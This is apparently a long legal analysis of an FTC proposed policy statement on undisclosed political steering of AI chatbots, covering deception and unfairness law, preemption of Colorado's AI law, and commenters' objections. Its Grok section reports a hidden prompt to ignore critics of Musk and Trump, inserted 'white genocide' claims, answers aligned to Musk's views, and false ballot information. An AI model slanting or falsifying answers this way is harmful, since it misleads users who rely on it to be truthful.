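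To show that people rely on chatbot answers, the FTC cites a Forbes column reporting that 91% of users do not check what AI tells them. It also cites research by Anthropic on people who ask Claude for guidance about relationships, personal development and spirituality. Both are evidence that a hidden slant could influence many people, but neither shows what users believe about the objectives that developers build into a model, which the FTC needs to establish. Someone who never checks an answer may trust the developer to be neutral, or may not care enough to check.

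The evidence that companies steer their models in secret is the weakest of all. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), written by a former director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning, traces it to a single Fox News article. The article described remarks by an Anthropic employee who, according to its headline, had suggested that AI "overcorrection" could address historical injustices. Such a remark might justify asking Anthropic some questions, but it does not establish that Anthropic trained Claude to misstate facts, let alone that other companies did the same.

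Sayyed observes that the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims and argues that it should meet a similar standard itself. The FTC could gather the evidence it needs through its power to order special reports, which it used in September 2025 to get information from seven companies with consumer chatbots for a study of child safety. It could ask developers what objectives they train for, what their internal tests of political slant have found and how much of this they tell users.

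The precedents the FTC cites involve more conventional false advertising. DoNotPay claimed that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer, and Air AI misleadingly claimed that its product could replace customer service staff. The FTC could test both claims by checking whether the products worked. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes that nothing in the proposal connects these cases to ideological steering, for which the FTC's examples are all hypothetical.

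### What the FTC would leave alone

The FTC largely excludes hallucinations from its theory, though a company that misrepresented how often its model hallucinates could still be liable. A footnote also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. The FTC takes no position on whether steering might be unfair as well as deceptive, so its theory depends entirely on what consumers believe about the product.

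The table applies the proposal to some typical situations.

| What the company does | Likely position under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Its model invents a fact because of a technical limit | No violation in itself |
| It understates how often its model invents facts | Possible deception |
| Its model refuses to write malicious code | Exempt |
| It secretly trains the model to distort facts for an ideological reason | Likely deception |
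| It does the same but tells users prominently and repeatedly | Probably no deception |
| It secretly alters answers in order to comply with a state law | Possible deception, and the state law is no defence |
| Its model has a political slant that nobody intended | Outside the FTC's main target |

The last row covers much of what researchers measure when they test chatbots for political slant. The FTC's theory does not clearly apply to unintended slant, and the proposal leaves open what happens when a developer discovers the slant and doesn't disclose it.

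The exemptions are sensible policy, but they are hard to derive from the FTC's own premises. A user whose request is limited by an undisclosed safety rule also fails to get the best answer. Sayyed argues that deception law gives no reason to treat that user differently from one whose answer the developer has adjusted for equity, unless there is evidence that people expect the safety rule and not the adjustment. Such evidence might well exist, since most people probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but the FTC does not supply any. Its examples of forbidden objectives also all come from the political left, which adds to the free speech objections to the proposal.

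### How Colorado's law enters the argument

Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. It covered both deliberate bias and disparate impact, which occurs when a practice applies the same rule to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

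The legislature repealed that law and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which passed the state House by 57 votes to 6 on May 9, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Moriarty, the new version makes clear that AI systems are to be judged by existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but says the replacement "poses many of the same concerns". The agency's main concern is that a developer could still be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use its product. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and violations carry the penalties of Colorado's UDAP law.

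A simplified example shows how the FTC gets from this liability to deception:

1. A developer sells a lender a model that predicts which applicants will repay their loans. The model recommends approving 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another.
2. The developer fears that Colorado will treat the gap as unlawful discrimination and hold it partly responsible for the lender's decisions.
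3. It adjusts the model until the approval rates are 52% and 48%. The adjusted model is slightly worse at predicting who will repay.
4. It does not mention the adjustment and continues to advertise the most accurate predictions available.
5. The lender therefore buys a product that serves an objective it did not choose. In the FTC's view the developer has deceived it, and the wish to comply with Colorado law is no excuse.

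The example depends on the adjustment making the model less accurate, which does not always happen. If the original model had too little data about the second group and underestimated how often its members repay, correcting the error would both narrow the gap and improve the predictions. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the consumer law group NCLC objects that the FTC treats any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy, contrary to more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems. NCLC is right that the FTC cannot simply assume the trade-off, because whether it exists is an empirical question for each product.

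Whether a model's output is accurate also depends on what it is compared with. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks whether accuracy means reflecting the training data, even when the data are skewed, or reflecting the world. A model that reproduces a lender's past prejudice is accurate only with respect to its training data.

### Why the claim of preemption is weak

The FTC concedes that Congress never expressly said that the FTC Act overrides state law, so it must rely on implied preemption. Implied preemption can arise when federal law regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. The last two are forms of conflict preemption.

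Field preemption, in which federal law displaces all state law on a subject, is implausible because every state has its own UDAP law, many modeled on the federal one. The FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.*, a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law because the Natural Gas Act had created a comprehensive federal scheme. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) replies that no court has read the FTC Act this way. Courts also presume against preemption in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection.

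It is also possible to obey both laws. ICLE contrasts the FTC's claim with *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing*, in which state law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warning labels and federal law forbade them to change the labels on their own. The developer in the lending example, by contrast, can adjust the model as Colorado requires and tell the lender that it has done so. Once the lender knows, step 4 of the example no longer occurs, and there is no deception. The FTC itself says in the proposal that truthful disclosure can avert deception, which answers its claim that the two laws conflict.

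The FTC's best remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might argue that the state pressures developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully, which makes hidden distortion more likely. This is a plausible prediction about some companies, particularly those whose models serve many kinds of customers. But a law can give a company a reason to conceal something without requiring it to. If that were enough to create a conflict, a state sales tax would conflict with Section 5 whenever it gave shops a reason to advertise misleading prices. The FTC says that a state law requiring a firm to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, which is probably true, but it identifies no such law. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) points out that Colorado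 and several other states have in fact required companies to tell consumers more about their use of AI.

Ferguson may have had doubts about preemption himself. As Virginia's solicitor general he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine", and Moriarty reads the proposal's cautious wording in light of that view. In the key sentence, the FTC says only that state law implicitly gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with some federal scheme of regulation. The FTC doesn't name the FTC Act as the preempting law or say that Colorado's law conflicts with it, so the sentence would give a court little basis for striking down the Colorado law.

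A narrower version of the argument would be sound. State law is not a defence to a charge of deception under Section 5, and courts have upheld FTC action against conduct that state law permitted. In 1985, for instance, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC rule that prohibited debt-collection methods that states had allowed. Sayyed and ICLE both suggest that the FTC make only this narrower argument. The FTC could still bring a case against a developer that secretly altered its model to comply with Colorado's law, but that law would remain in force.

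The lawsuit over Colorado's law is unlikely to settle whether Section 5 preempts state law. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, challenging the original law on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. Three days later, according to PPC Land, a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the law, or any legislation amending it, until the state had finished making its rules and the court had ruled. The order gives developers temporary relief, but a ruling on equal protection would not resolve the preemption question. The FTC also says that a law restricting truthful speech to prevent disparate impact would violate the First Amendment, but it treats that issue as separate from preemption.

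### What a policy statement can and cannot do

Even a final version of the statement would not bind developers. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and prove that the company had deceived its customers. To make a binding rule for the whole industry, the agency would have to use Section 18 of the FTC Act, which requires it to give advance notice, hold informal hearings and define the forbidden practices "with specificity". A company could then challenge the rule in court. The undefined boundary between ordinary tuning and ideological steering would be a serious problem in such a proceeding.

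Courts also owe the FTC's reading of Section 5 less deference than they once might have. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. The FTC's opinion on preemption would also carry little weight, because in *Wyeth v. Levine* the Court gave limited weight to an agency's views on preemption announced without a proper opportunity for public comment. The FTC did invite comments this time, which may give its opinion somewhat more weight, but it did not begin a rulemaking.

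It was unusual for the FTC to invite comments. BCLP lists policy statements from 2022, 2023 and 2026 that the agency issued without first publishing a draft. BCLP suggests that the FTC may have wanted outside expertise after losing many of its technologists.

A policy statement can have considerable influence even though it has no legal force. The 1983 letter on deception was also a policy statement, which the FTC appended to a decision in a case, and lawyers have used its three elements ever since. A statement also guides the agency's staff on what to investigate, and a company may change its product before any judge has considered the statement, simply to avoid being the first target. For example, Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) already advises companies to check whether their public claims match the objectives for which they optimise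 their models, and to document decisions about steering. This advice is reasonable under existing law.

### Who objected, and on what grounds

Even organisations that share the administration's dislike of state AI laws asked the FTC to narrow its proposal. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer argue that companies generally cannot build fifty versions of the same chatbot, so the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. But they deny that Section 5 is a "blank check" for policing what algorithms say, and they think a national framework should come from Congress. ICLE also favours uniform federal policy but wants the proposal substantially revised. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems but urges the agency to be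 restrained about its own authority.

ACT, which represents app developers, asked the FTC to clarify that it was not creating a new duty governing how companies design every AI system, and to judge expectations product by product. That approach would remove the industry-wide promise on which the FTC's first premise depends. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, was more supportive. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it accepts that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue but complains that the proposal overlooks a significant source of the problem.

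Civil liberties and consumer groups mostly wanted the FTC to abandon the proposal. The EFF, writing with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argued that the proposal exceeds the agency's powers under Section 5 and that the FTC cannot displace state laws that Congress has left in place. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also called for its withdrawal. EPIC described the proposal as an attempt to get around Congress, which had already refused to stop the states. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had argued in March, before the draft appeared, that Section 5 by its terms preempts no state law.

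The two sides describe the burden of state regulation differently. R Street counts more than 1,800 pending AI measures, most of them in the states. EPIC counts about 1,400 bills introduced in the states so far in 2026, but adds that more than 80% of state AI bills fail and that most cover narrow matters such as deepfakes or school courses. The number of bills is therefore a poor measure of what developers must obey. A few broad laws like Colorado's could still impose large costs, but those costs are for Congress to weigh and do not show that any of the laws requires deception.

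Ferguson's dissent in an earlier case complicates the question of authority. When the FTC referred a complaint against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to the Justice Department, he wrote that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what he objected to. Around the same time, several states accused Snap of falsely presenting its My AI chatbot as safe for teenagers. If the federal complaint was similar, it rested on a much more definite promise than the one Ferguson now finds in the whole industry's marketing.

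The proposal also poses a risk to its supporters. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* warns that a future administration more inclined to regulate could use the same preemption theory in reverse. A later FTC might decide, for example, that a conservative state's ban on "woke" chatbots pressures developers to distort their answers and therefore conflicts with Section 5.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted, revised or withdrawn the proposal since the comment period closed. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposed policy statement, with no correction or effective date. Section 5 applies to AI companies as it did before July 2026, and no court has yet had to decide whether undisclosed political steering violates it.

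## Whether a slanted answer meets the legal test of deception

UDAP laws do not forbid slanted answers as such, so a court would look first at what the developer promised. An official would then have to prove that the promise was false, that it was likely to mislead reasonable users, and that the truth mattered to them. If two chatbots gave the same answer to the same political question, only one developer might have broken the law, because the two had made different promises.

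### Common ground between the FTC and its main critic

Bilal Sayyed, the FTC's former policy director, wrote the most careful criticism of the agency's theory, but he accepts much of it. He agrees that AI companies are not exempt from Section 5. The FTC has already acted against firms that overstated what their AI could do, such as the facial recognition software seller IntelliVision, and Sayyed thinks the ordinary test applies to them unchanged. He also calls hidden steering "a genuine consumer protection concern" and concludes that it can deceive people if it is material and contradicts what the company has told them.

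Sayyed also concedes that motive is no defence. A developer that secretly tilts its model's answers is equally liable, if the tilt misleads users, whether it wants to please a politician, avoid bad publicity or comply with a state law. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, object that the FTC has no power over speech unless the speaker has an economic motive. But that requirement concerns why a company advertises, not why it tilts its product, and a company selling subscriptions plainly advertises for money.

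Techdirt complains that the FTC's proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The FTC does not have to find a deceived consumer, because the legal test is whether a practice is likely to mislead. The failure to identify a false advertisement is a more serious gap.

### Express promises, implied promises and puffery

If a developer advertises that its chatbot "never takes political sides", the words themselves establish the claim. Most chatbot marketing is vaguer, so the FTC has to rely on implied claims, and a leading case on how to prove those concerned advertisements for cheese.

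In the 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices. It responded with advertisements that said each Kraft Single was made with five ounces of milk and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. The statement about milk was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. After viewing the advertisements, the FTC decided that they conveyed two false messages: that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that it had more than an imitation slice.

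Kraft argued that the FTC should never find an implied claim without a survey or other outside evidence of what consumers understood. Flaum (1992), writing for a federal appeals court in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, rejected this argument. He held that the FTC may rely on its own reading if the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, he wrote, and the FTC had no licence to go on a "fishing expedition" for the barely discernible ones. He also thought there were compelling policy reasons to make outside evidence the normal practice, though the law did not require it.

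The FTC can make a respectable argument about chatbots from this starting point. Its 1983 letter states that anyone who offers a product for sale implies that the product is fit for its purpose. A company that sells a chatbot for answering questions therefore implies that the chatbot will try to answer them, and the FTC needs no survey to establish this. The company also implies, almost as obviously, that it has not secretly instructed the chatbot to lie. An implied promise that the chatbot's answers favour neither party in political disputes is much further along Flaum's continuum, and the FTC would need evidence that the company had made it.

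Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC skips this step when it infers a single promise from the whole industry's slogans. He wants evidence for each company and each claim, and points out that the FTC itself describes AI systems as products that "purport to only strive for" complete accuracy. The Cato Institute similarly accuses the agency of exaggerating some of the companies' promises and minimising others.

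Szóka and colleagues define puffery as a claim that nobody can measure or prove false. "Neutral" is a borderline case by this standard, since a tester can measure it only after choosing a definition. Puffery also has a limit that matters for hidden steering. The FTC said in a 1966 case, which it quotes in its 1983 letter, that a seller who makes a statement to deceive buyers cannot excuse it as puffing.

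In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" and the absence of political prejudice. The TechFreedom paper argues that the FTC could not have enforced even that promise, which is far more explicit than anything the FTC quotes from an AI company. This is probably right if an official would have had to read the articles and decide whether they were fair. But if the publisher had secretly let a political party approve its entries on living politicians, an official could have proved the promise false from the correspondence alone.

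The FTC could find out what chatbot marketing conveys by running a copy test, which is a survey about an advertisement. It would show one group a developer's product page and another the same page without the disputed slogans, then ask both groups how they think the company designed the chatbot's answers about politics. If many more people in the first group believed that the company had no political aims, the slogans would be conveying that message. If the belief were equally common in both groups, it would have come from somewhere else, and the slogans would be poor evidence of a promise.

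### Facts, opinions and mixtures of the two

Anyone can check that a chatbot is wrong by ten years if it dates the Civil Rights Act to 1954, but a ranking of presidents on antisemitism can't be checked in the same way. The ranking may depend on factual claims that can be true or false, such as whether a president made a certain remark. But two chatbots could rely on the same facts and still rank the presidents differently, because one gives more weight to what presidents said and the other to their policy towards Israel. The FTC generally does not take action over such judgements if consumers understand where they come from.

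Sayyed would therefore confine the FTC's theory to things an official can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources the company identified, or avoided data the company said it would avoid. He would not let the FTC treat an answer's viewpoint or persuasiveness as true or false. This is the best limit anyone has proposed. It would still allow a case against a developer that claimed to answer election questions only from official records but also fed its chatbot a party's press releases.

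The FTC's case against Agora Financial shows how a court can apply such a limit. Agora published a book setting out a protocol for reducing the symptoms of type 2 diabetes. As Szóka and colleagues recount, a federal court in 2020 declined to judge the book's medical theories but found two false statements in its advertising. Agora had said that the protocol had nothing to do with changing one's diet, when part of it was entirely about diet. It had also said that the protocol was scientifically proven to reverse diabetes in 28 days, when nobody had tested this.

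The TechFreedom paper argues that political claims are different because an official could not test a promise of accuracy without deciding which political theories are correct. That is true when the only evidence is the chatbot's answers. But if the official has a copy of a hidden instruction to favour one party, they can compare it with the marketing as easily as they could check whether a book has a section on diet.

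An opinion can also be deceptive, though only in narrow circumstances. The FTC may act if the speaker misrepresents the basis of the opinion or the qualifications of the person who holds it. Suppose a chatbot tells users that its ranking of presidents reflects a survey of historians, when the developer has instructed it to put one president last. The ranking would still be an opinion, but the claim about the survey would be a false statement of fact.

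### What users may expect of a model's training

The FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe, and two of its cases from the 1970s show the limits of this. In one, a dealer sold late-model used cars without telling buyers how the cars had been used. The FTC reasoned that people who pay close to list price for a nearly new car assume that nobody has used it in a way that seriously reduced its value. In the other, shops in Alaska sold unmarked craft items. The FTC's lawyers alleged that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made the items by hand, but the lawyers did not show that buyers thought so, and the Commission dismissed the complaint.

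A secret instruction to favour a candidate resembles the undisclosed history of the used car. Hardly any user would expect such an instruction, so an official could reasonably ask a court to presume that the failure to disclose it misled people. A mild preference for one school of economics, picked up from the training data, is more like the Alaskan crafts. Some users may assume the chatbot has no such preference, others may assume it has one, and many have probably never thought about it.

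The FTC's figure on how few users check chatbot answers does not settle whether a slanted answer is deceptive, because it concerns users' reliance on answers and not their beliefs about how the chatbot was trained. It also probably understates how many users check. According to Szóka and colleagues, the figure comes from an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. That would presumably exclude someone who checked an answer only on a newspaper's website.

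Better evidence of trust exists, but it has the same gap. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) cites a study whose participants rated text by people and by language models as about equally competent and trustworthy. FDD infers that hidden influences on chatbots could mislead many people. That is a fair inference about the possible scale of the harm, but the study did not establish whether people think chatbots are politically neutral.

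Users may also want incompatible things. ZwillGen asks whether a developer that trains its model not to flatter users has overridden their objectives or prevented inaccuracy. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to confirm that her party's tax plan will raise wages. A model that agrees gives her what she asked for, but one that mentions the contrary evidence may serve her better. An official who doesn't know which answer she expected cannot say which developer steered its model away from her objective.

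The FTC does not have to show that most users were likely to be misled, only that a significant minority of reasonable consumers were. So even if most people assume that every chatbot leans one way or the other, an official could rely on those who reasonably assume otherwise. But each new public complaint about biased chatbots, including those from officials, makes it a little harder to argue that a user could reasonably assume a chatbot is neutral.

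### When a slant matters to the buyer

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since companies rarely pay to advertise qualities customers do not care about. It also presumes that a claim or omission is material if the company meant to convey an implied claim, if the claim concerns health or safety, or if the company knew or should have known that buyers would need the information it left out. It often presumes the same of claims about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose or how well it works. In other cases the FTC may need evidence, such as a consumer survey, credible testimony or proof that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature.

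Accuracy is clearly central to a product that people use to get answers. On politics, though, the FTC's strongest point is that the FTC takes consumers' preferences as given. A Republican who would cancel her subscription on learning that the developer secretly favoured Democrats would not have to prove that the favouritism made the answers worse. It is also enough if the truth would have changed how she used the product, for instance by making her check its answers about an election, even if she would have kept her subscription.

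Sayyed does not deny that users might care, but he wants the FTC to prove it. The agency promised in its 1983 letter to take "special caution" with implied claims that no presumption covers, and he thinks it ignored that promise by presuming materiality for a whole industry. He also notes that a slant may affect only a small share of answers, so someone who uses a chatbot to write code and plan meals might never encounter it.

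*Kraft* suggests how much proof of materiality would be enough. The court upheld the FTC's finding of materiality even though only 1.7% of respondents in a Kraft survey said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the lost calcium. In other Kraft surveys, 71% of respondents had rated calcium as extremely or very important to their decision to buy, and Kraft had kept running the advertisements despite repeated warnings because it believed they increased sales. An official would therefore not need to show that users would abandon a chatbot over its politics. Comparable surveys, or internal messages about how well a claim of neutrality was helping sales, might be enough. The FTC has cited no such evidence.

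The presumption that express claims are material also has an exception for claims that a company makes because the government demands them. This exception could become important, because a procurement rule that the government proposed in June 2026 would require AI contractors to supply a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". Szóka and colleagues argue that a claim made to meet this requirement is no evidence of what consumers want. They are right that the presumption would not apply, although the FTC could still prove materiality in some other way.

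Sayyed gives another reason for restraint. The FTC has said that it will look closely before acting against products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because their sellers depend on satisfied customers. He suggests that many chatbots fit this description, but admits that some answers are harder to evaluate. Hidden political steering is probably among the hardest things to evaluate, because users see only the answers.

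### A "politically neutral" chatbot with a hidden instruction

Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as "politically neutral" but, shortly before an election, secretly instructs it to describe one candidate's record favourably and leave out her criminal conviction. This is deception on almost any reading of the law. The claim of neutrality is express, so the FTC can presume that it is material. Although "neutral" may be vague, no reasonable meaning of the word covers a secret instruction to help a candidate. An official could prove the case by comparing the instruction with the advertisement, without judging the candidate or the chatbot's answers about her.

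The verdict could change if the developer had added the instruction to correct an imbalance. Its tests might have shown that the model criticised this candidate more harshly than her opponent for the same conduct. Motive would still be no defence to a false claim, but the claim of neutrality might then be true. The official would need both the instruction and the test results to tell.

A developer that advertises neutrality without testing for it also takes a risk, even if it has added no instruction. The FTC treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for making it. ZwillGen recommends this approach for AI generally, which means identifying what the company claimed and asking for its evidence. The method works only for claims specific enough to test, such as "gives equally favourable answers about both parties' candidates". A claim to be "neutral", with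 no further detail, could lead to a dispute over what the word means.

### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk promoted xAI's Grok as a "maximum-truth-seeking AI", but three episodes in 2025 cast doubt on that description. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who it said had acted without approval. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July, the Associated Press reported that a new version of Grok was searching for Musk's views before answering questions. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) cites the South African claims and the searches as evidence that Grok tends to favour its owner's opinions.

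Sayyed and TechFreedom both classify "truth-seeking" as puffery, and nobody can measure how diligently a program seeks the truth. But the phrase also describes what a company is trying to build, and a company can lie about that. The February instruction contradicted even a loose meaning of "truth-seeking", because it excluded evidence according to whom that evidence criticised. It would also have contradicted xAI's later promise of "unfiltered answers", which is easier to test. But the FTC took that phrase from xAI's website in May 2026, so an official would have to show that xAI was already using it in February 2025.

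On these facts, the February episode supports a plausible deception claim. xAI's statement that an employee acted alone would not be a complete defence, because deception does not require intent. But that statement and the company's quick removal of the instruction would make a case less attractive to bring.

The May episode is a weaker case for deception. Users who asked about other topics and received a paragraph on South Africa could see that the chatbot was malfunctioning, so the replies were unlikely to mislead them about its design. Users who asked about South Africa itself had no such warning, so an official would do better to concentrate on them.

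Whether the July episode was deceptive depends on what xAI intended or knew. If the company had designed Grok to look up Musk's opinion and present the result as Grok's own analysis, it would have misrepresented the basis of Grok's answer. xAI said that when users asked the model what it thought, it searched for what Musk or the company had said in order to align with them. The company then changed the prompt. If that account is correct, nobody designed the behaviour, and it falls outside the FTC's theory of deliberate steering. Some users could also see the searches in Grok's displayed reasoning. A deception claim would therefore be weak unless xAI's records contradicted its explanation.

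Jindia and colleagues do not want the FTC to use its proposed policy against Grok. They think such a case would raise the same First Amendment problems as one against a progressive chatbot, which is at least a consistent position. Sayyed would allow cases about hidden steering but insists that the FTC apply the same principle whatever the steering's objective. If the FTC accepted his view, it could not investigate Anthropic over an employee's remark about historical injustice while ignoring an actual instruction to Grok to disregard criticism of Musk and Trump.

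### Rankings, censored subjects and open partisanship

A general assistant does not deceive anyone merely by ranking the presidents. Its developer may have advertised accuracy, but a user who asks for a ranking is asking for a judgement. On the public evidence, the same is true of the answers that Missouri complained about. It would be different if the developer had secretly dictated the order, or had advertised the rankings as the result of a method the chatbot did not use. A single invented quotation in support of a ranking would be a factual error, but would not on its own show that the developer had misrepresented the product.

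Suppose a Chinese developer sells Americans an assistant trained to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Whether its answers are deceptive depends on how it avoids these subjects. The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, but it does act against omissions that make the rest of a statement misleading. If the assistant says it cannot discuss the killings, users know to look elsewhere. But users get a false picture of what happened if it answers a question about Beijing in June 1989 with a seemingly complete account that leaves the killings out.

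A developer that advertised such an assistant as accurate would probably be deceiving its customers. The facts are easy to verify, the developer knows that the answers don't match its advertising, and wanting to comply with Chinese law is no more a defence than any other motive. Its best argument would be that Americans expect a Chinese chatbot to follow Chinese censorship rules. That argument would fail if an American firm offered the same model under its own brand without disclosing its origin, although the American firm would then be the more obvious target.

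FDD wants companies to disclose when a chatbot's answer relies heavily on an adversary government's sources. Its researchers found that American chatbots cite state-aligned media disproportionately often on questions about international conflicts, largely because such outlets publish a great deal and are free to read. FDD compares its proposal to the FTC's guidance that people who endorse products should reveal hidden connections to the seller. The comparison is weak for an American developer whose chatbot cites a Russian outlet because the outlet is free, since the developer has no connection with the Russian government to reveal. It fits much better when a developer trains its model to satisfy a government's censors.

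A chatbot openly sold as conservative or progressive is the easiest to defend. Users know about the slant and may have chosen the product because of it, so the slant itself does not mislead them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC would require more prominent and persistent disclosure the further a product departs from ordinary expectations. A chatbot with its politics in its name should meet that standard easily. The FTC also judges marketing aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group, and people shopping for a conservative chatbot presumably expect conservative answers.

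A political label would not excuse every deception. A company that trained its "progressive" chatbot to misstate crime figures while advertising them as accurate would still be making a false claim, because the label does not warn users that its statistics may be invented. The label also would not protect a company that sold a "conservative" chatbot and secretly instructed it to move its users to the left.

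### Whether a hidden slant is unfair

An official who cannot prove deception might allege unfairness instead. Sayyed thinks the FTC was sensible to leave unfairness out of its proposal, because an official would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

Avoidability is the official's strongest point. Szóka and colleagues argue that users can easily switch between chatbots and compare their answers. Sayyed's response to this kind of argument is that alternatives are not enough if a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. The FTC's 1980 letter supports him. In it, the FTC lists withholding critical performance data among the practices that prevent buyers from choosing properly, and recognises that hiring experts to test every product would be too expensive for most people. Pew research cited by FDD found that users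 of AI search summaries click on the cited sources only about 1% of the time, so few people are likely to discover a slant by accident.

The FTC once used its unfairness authority to address a similar lack of information about home insulation. Buyers could not compare products because manufacturers had no standard way to measure how well insulation worked. The FTC prescribed a test and required companies to disclose the result. Buyers of chatbots face the same difficulty with political slant, for which the industry has no agreed measure. But people who chose poor insulation paid more to heat their homes, and it is much harder to say what somebody loses by reading an unwelcome opinion.

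An unfairness case would most likely fail for that reason. Sayyed classes answers that a user finds politically disagreeable as a subjective harm, which the FTC does not ordinarily count. The official could reply that a small harm to a large number of people may be substantial, and about half of American adults now use chatbots. However, the harm to each person must still be of a kind the law recognises, such as financial loss or danger to health, and irritation at an answer is not, however many people feel it.

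False information about voting comes closer. Before the 2024 election, Grok told users that Kamala Harris had missed the deadline to appear on the ballot in nine states, and the error persisted for more than a week, according to Jindia and colleagues. A voter who stayed home because of such an answer would have lost a vote, which is a more definite harm than lost peace of mind. But the FTC's usual examples of injury involve money, health or safety, and a court would have to extend them to cover a lost vote. The injury would also come from the false statement about the ballot, regardless of which candidate it hurt.

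Whether the benefits outweigh the harm would depend on what caused the slant. Fine-tuning that leaves a model with a mild political tendency may also make it safer and more useful, and the FTC must consider the burdens of any remedy, including those on the flow of information. A secret instruction to promote a candidate has no comparable benefit for users. An official challenging such an instruction might therefore satisfy two parts of the unfairness test and still lose for lack of a recognised injury. A deception claim about the same instruction could succeed if the company had advertised its product as neutral.

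Officials could not easily fill the gap by appealing to public policy. In 1980 the FTC said that a policy must be well established and widely shared before the agency relies on it heavily to show unfairness, and that the policy should come from formal sources such as statutes and court decisions. Sayyed doubts that President Trump's recent executive orders against ideological bias in AI meet this standard.

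## Earlier attempts against news organisations and platforms

Campaigners and officials accused media companies of hiding a political slant long before chatbots existed. Their targets have included a cable news channel, a video site, an email service and a news app. None of these disputes has ended in a ruling that the company deceived its users. Some of the reasons for this apply equally to chatbots, while others depend on the statute the complainant chose or on how little evidence there was.

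### Fox News and "Fair and Balanced"

In July 2004 two advocacy groups, MoveOn.org and Common Cause, asked the FTC to stop Fox News from using the slogan "Fair and Balanced". They alleged that the channel's reports were "deliberately and consistently distorted and twisted" to promote the Republican Party, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *FTC petition challenges Fox slogan*. Fox's spokeswoman dismissed the petition as a publicity stunt. The groups were seeking publicity. Eggerton reports in *FTC Won't Investigate Fox Slogan* that MoveOn was backing *Outfoxed*, a documentary attacking the channel, and that about 20 of its members walked to Fox's headquarters and taped complaints to the window.

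Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, turned the petition down the same day. He said he knew of no case in which the agency had investigated a news organisation's slogan. He argued that the FTC could not evaluate this one without evaluating the news itself, which was "a task the First Amendment leaves to the American people". The Commission itself did not issue a decision, so the chairman's refusal is evidence of how the agency saw its role but is not binding.

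Common Cause's president, Chellie Pingree, told the Associated Press that Fox had no legal duty to be fair and balanced, only a duty not to market itself that way, according to Next TV's *FTC Shies Away from 'Fair and Balanced' Flap*. She was treating the slogan as commercial speech, which the government may police for deception even when the product is news. She was right about the principle, since the First Amendment does not protect a newspaper that lies about its subscription price. But Muris's objection was about proof, because the slogan is false only if the coverage is unfair, and an official cannot decide that without judging the coverage. If Fox had advertised that it gave both parties equal airtime, the FTC could have checked the claim by timing the broadcasts.

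In Techdirt, Keith Fentonmiller cites the Fox refusal to argue against the FTC's chatbot proposal. He says the proposal's reasoning would apply to any outlet that promises accuracy while exercising editorial judgement. The New York Times has promised "All the News That's Fit to Print" since 1897, Newsmax tells viewers it delivers "real news", and Breitbart's guidelines promise to report the truth "accurately and fairly". If the FTC treated the phrase "truth-seeking AI companion" as an enforceable promise, it would have to explain why these statements are different.

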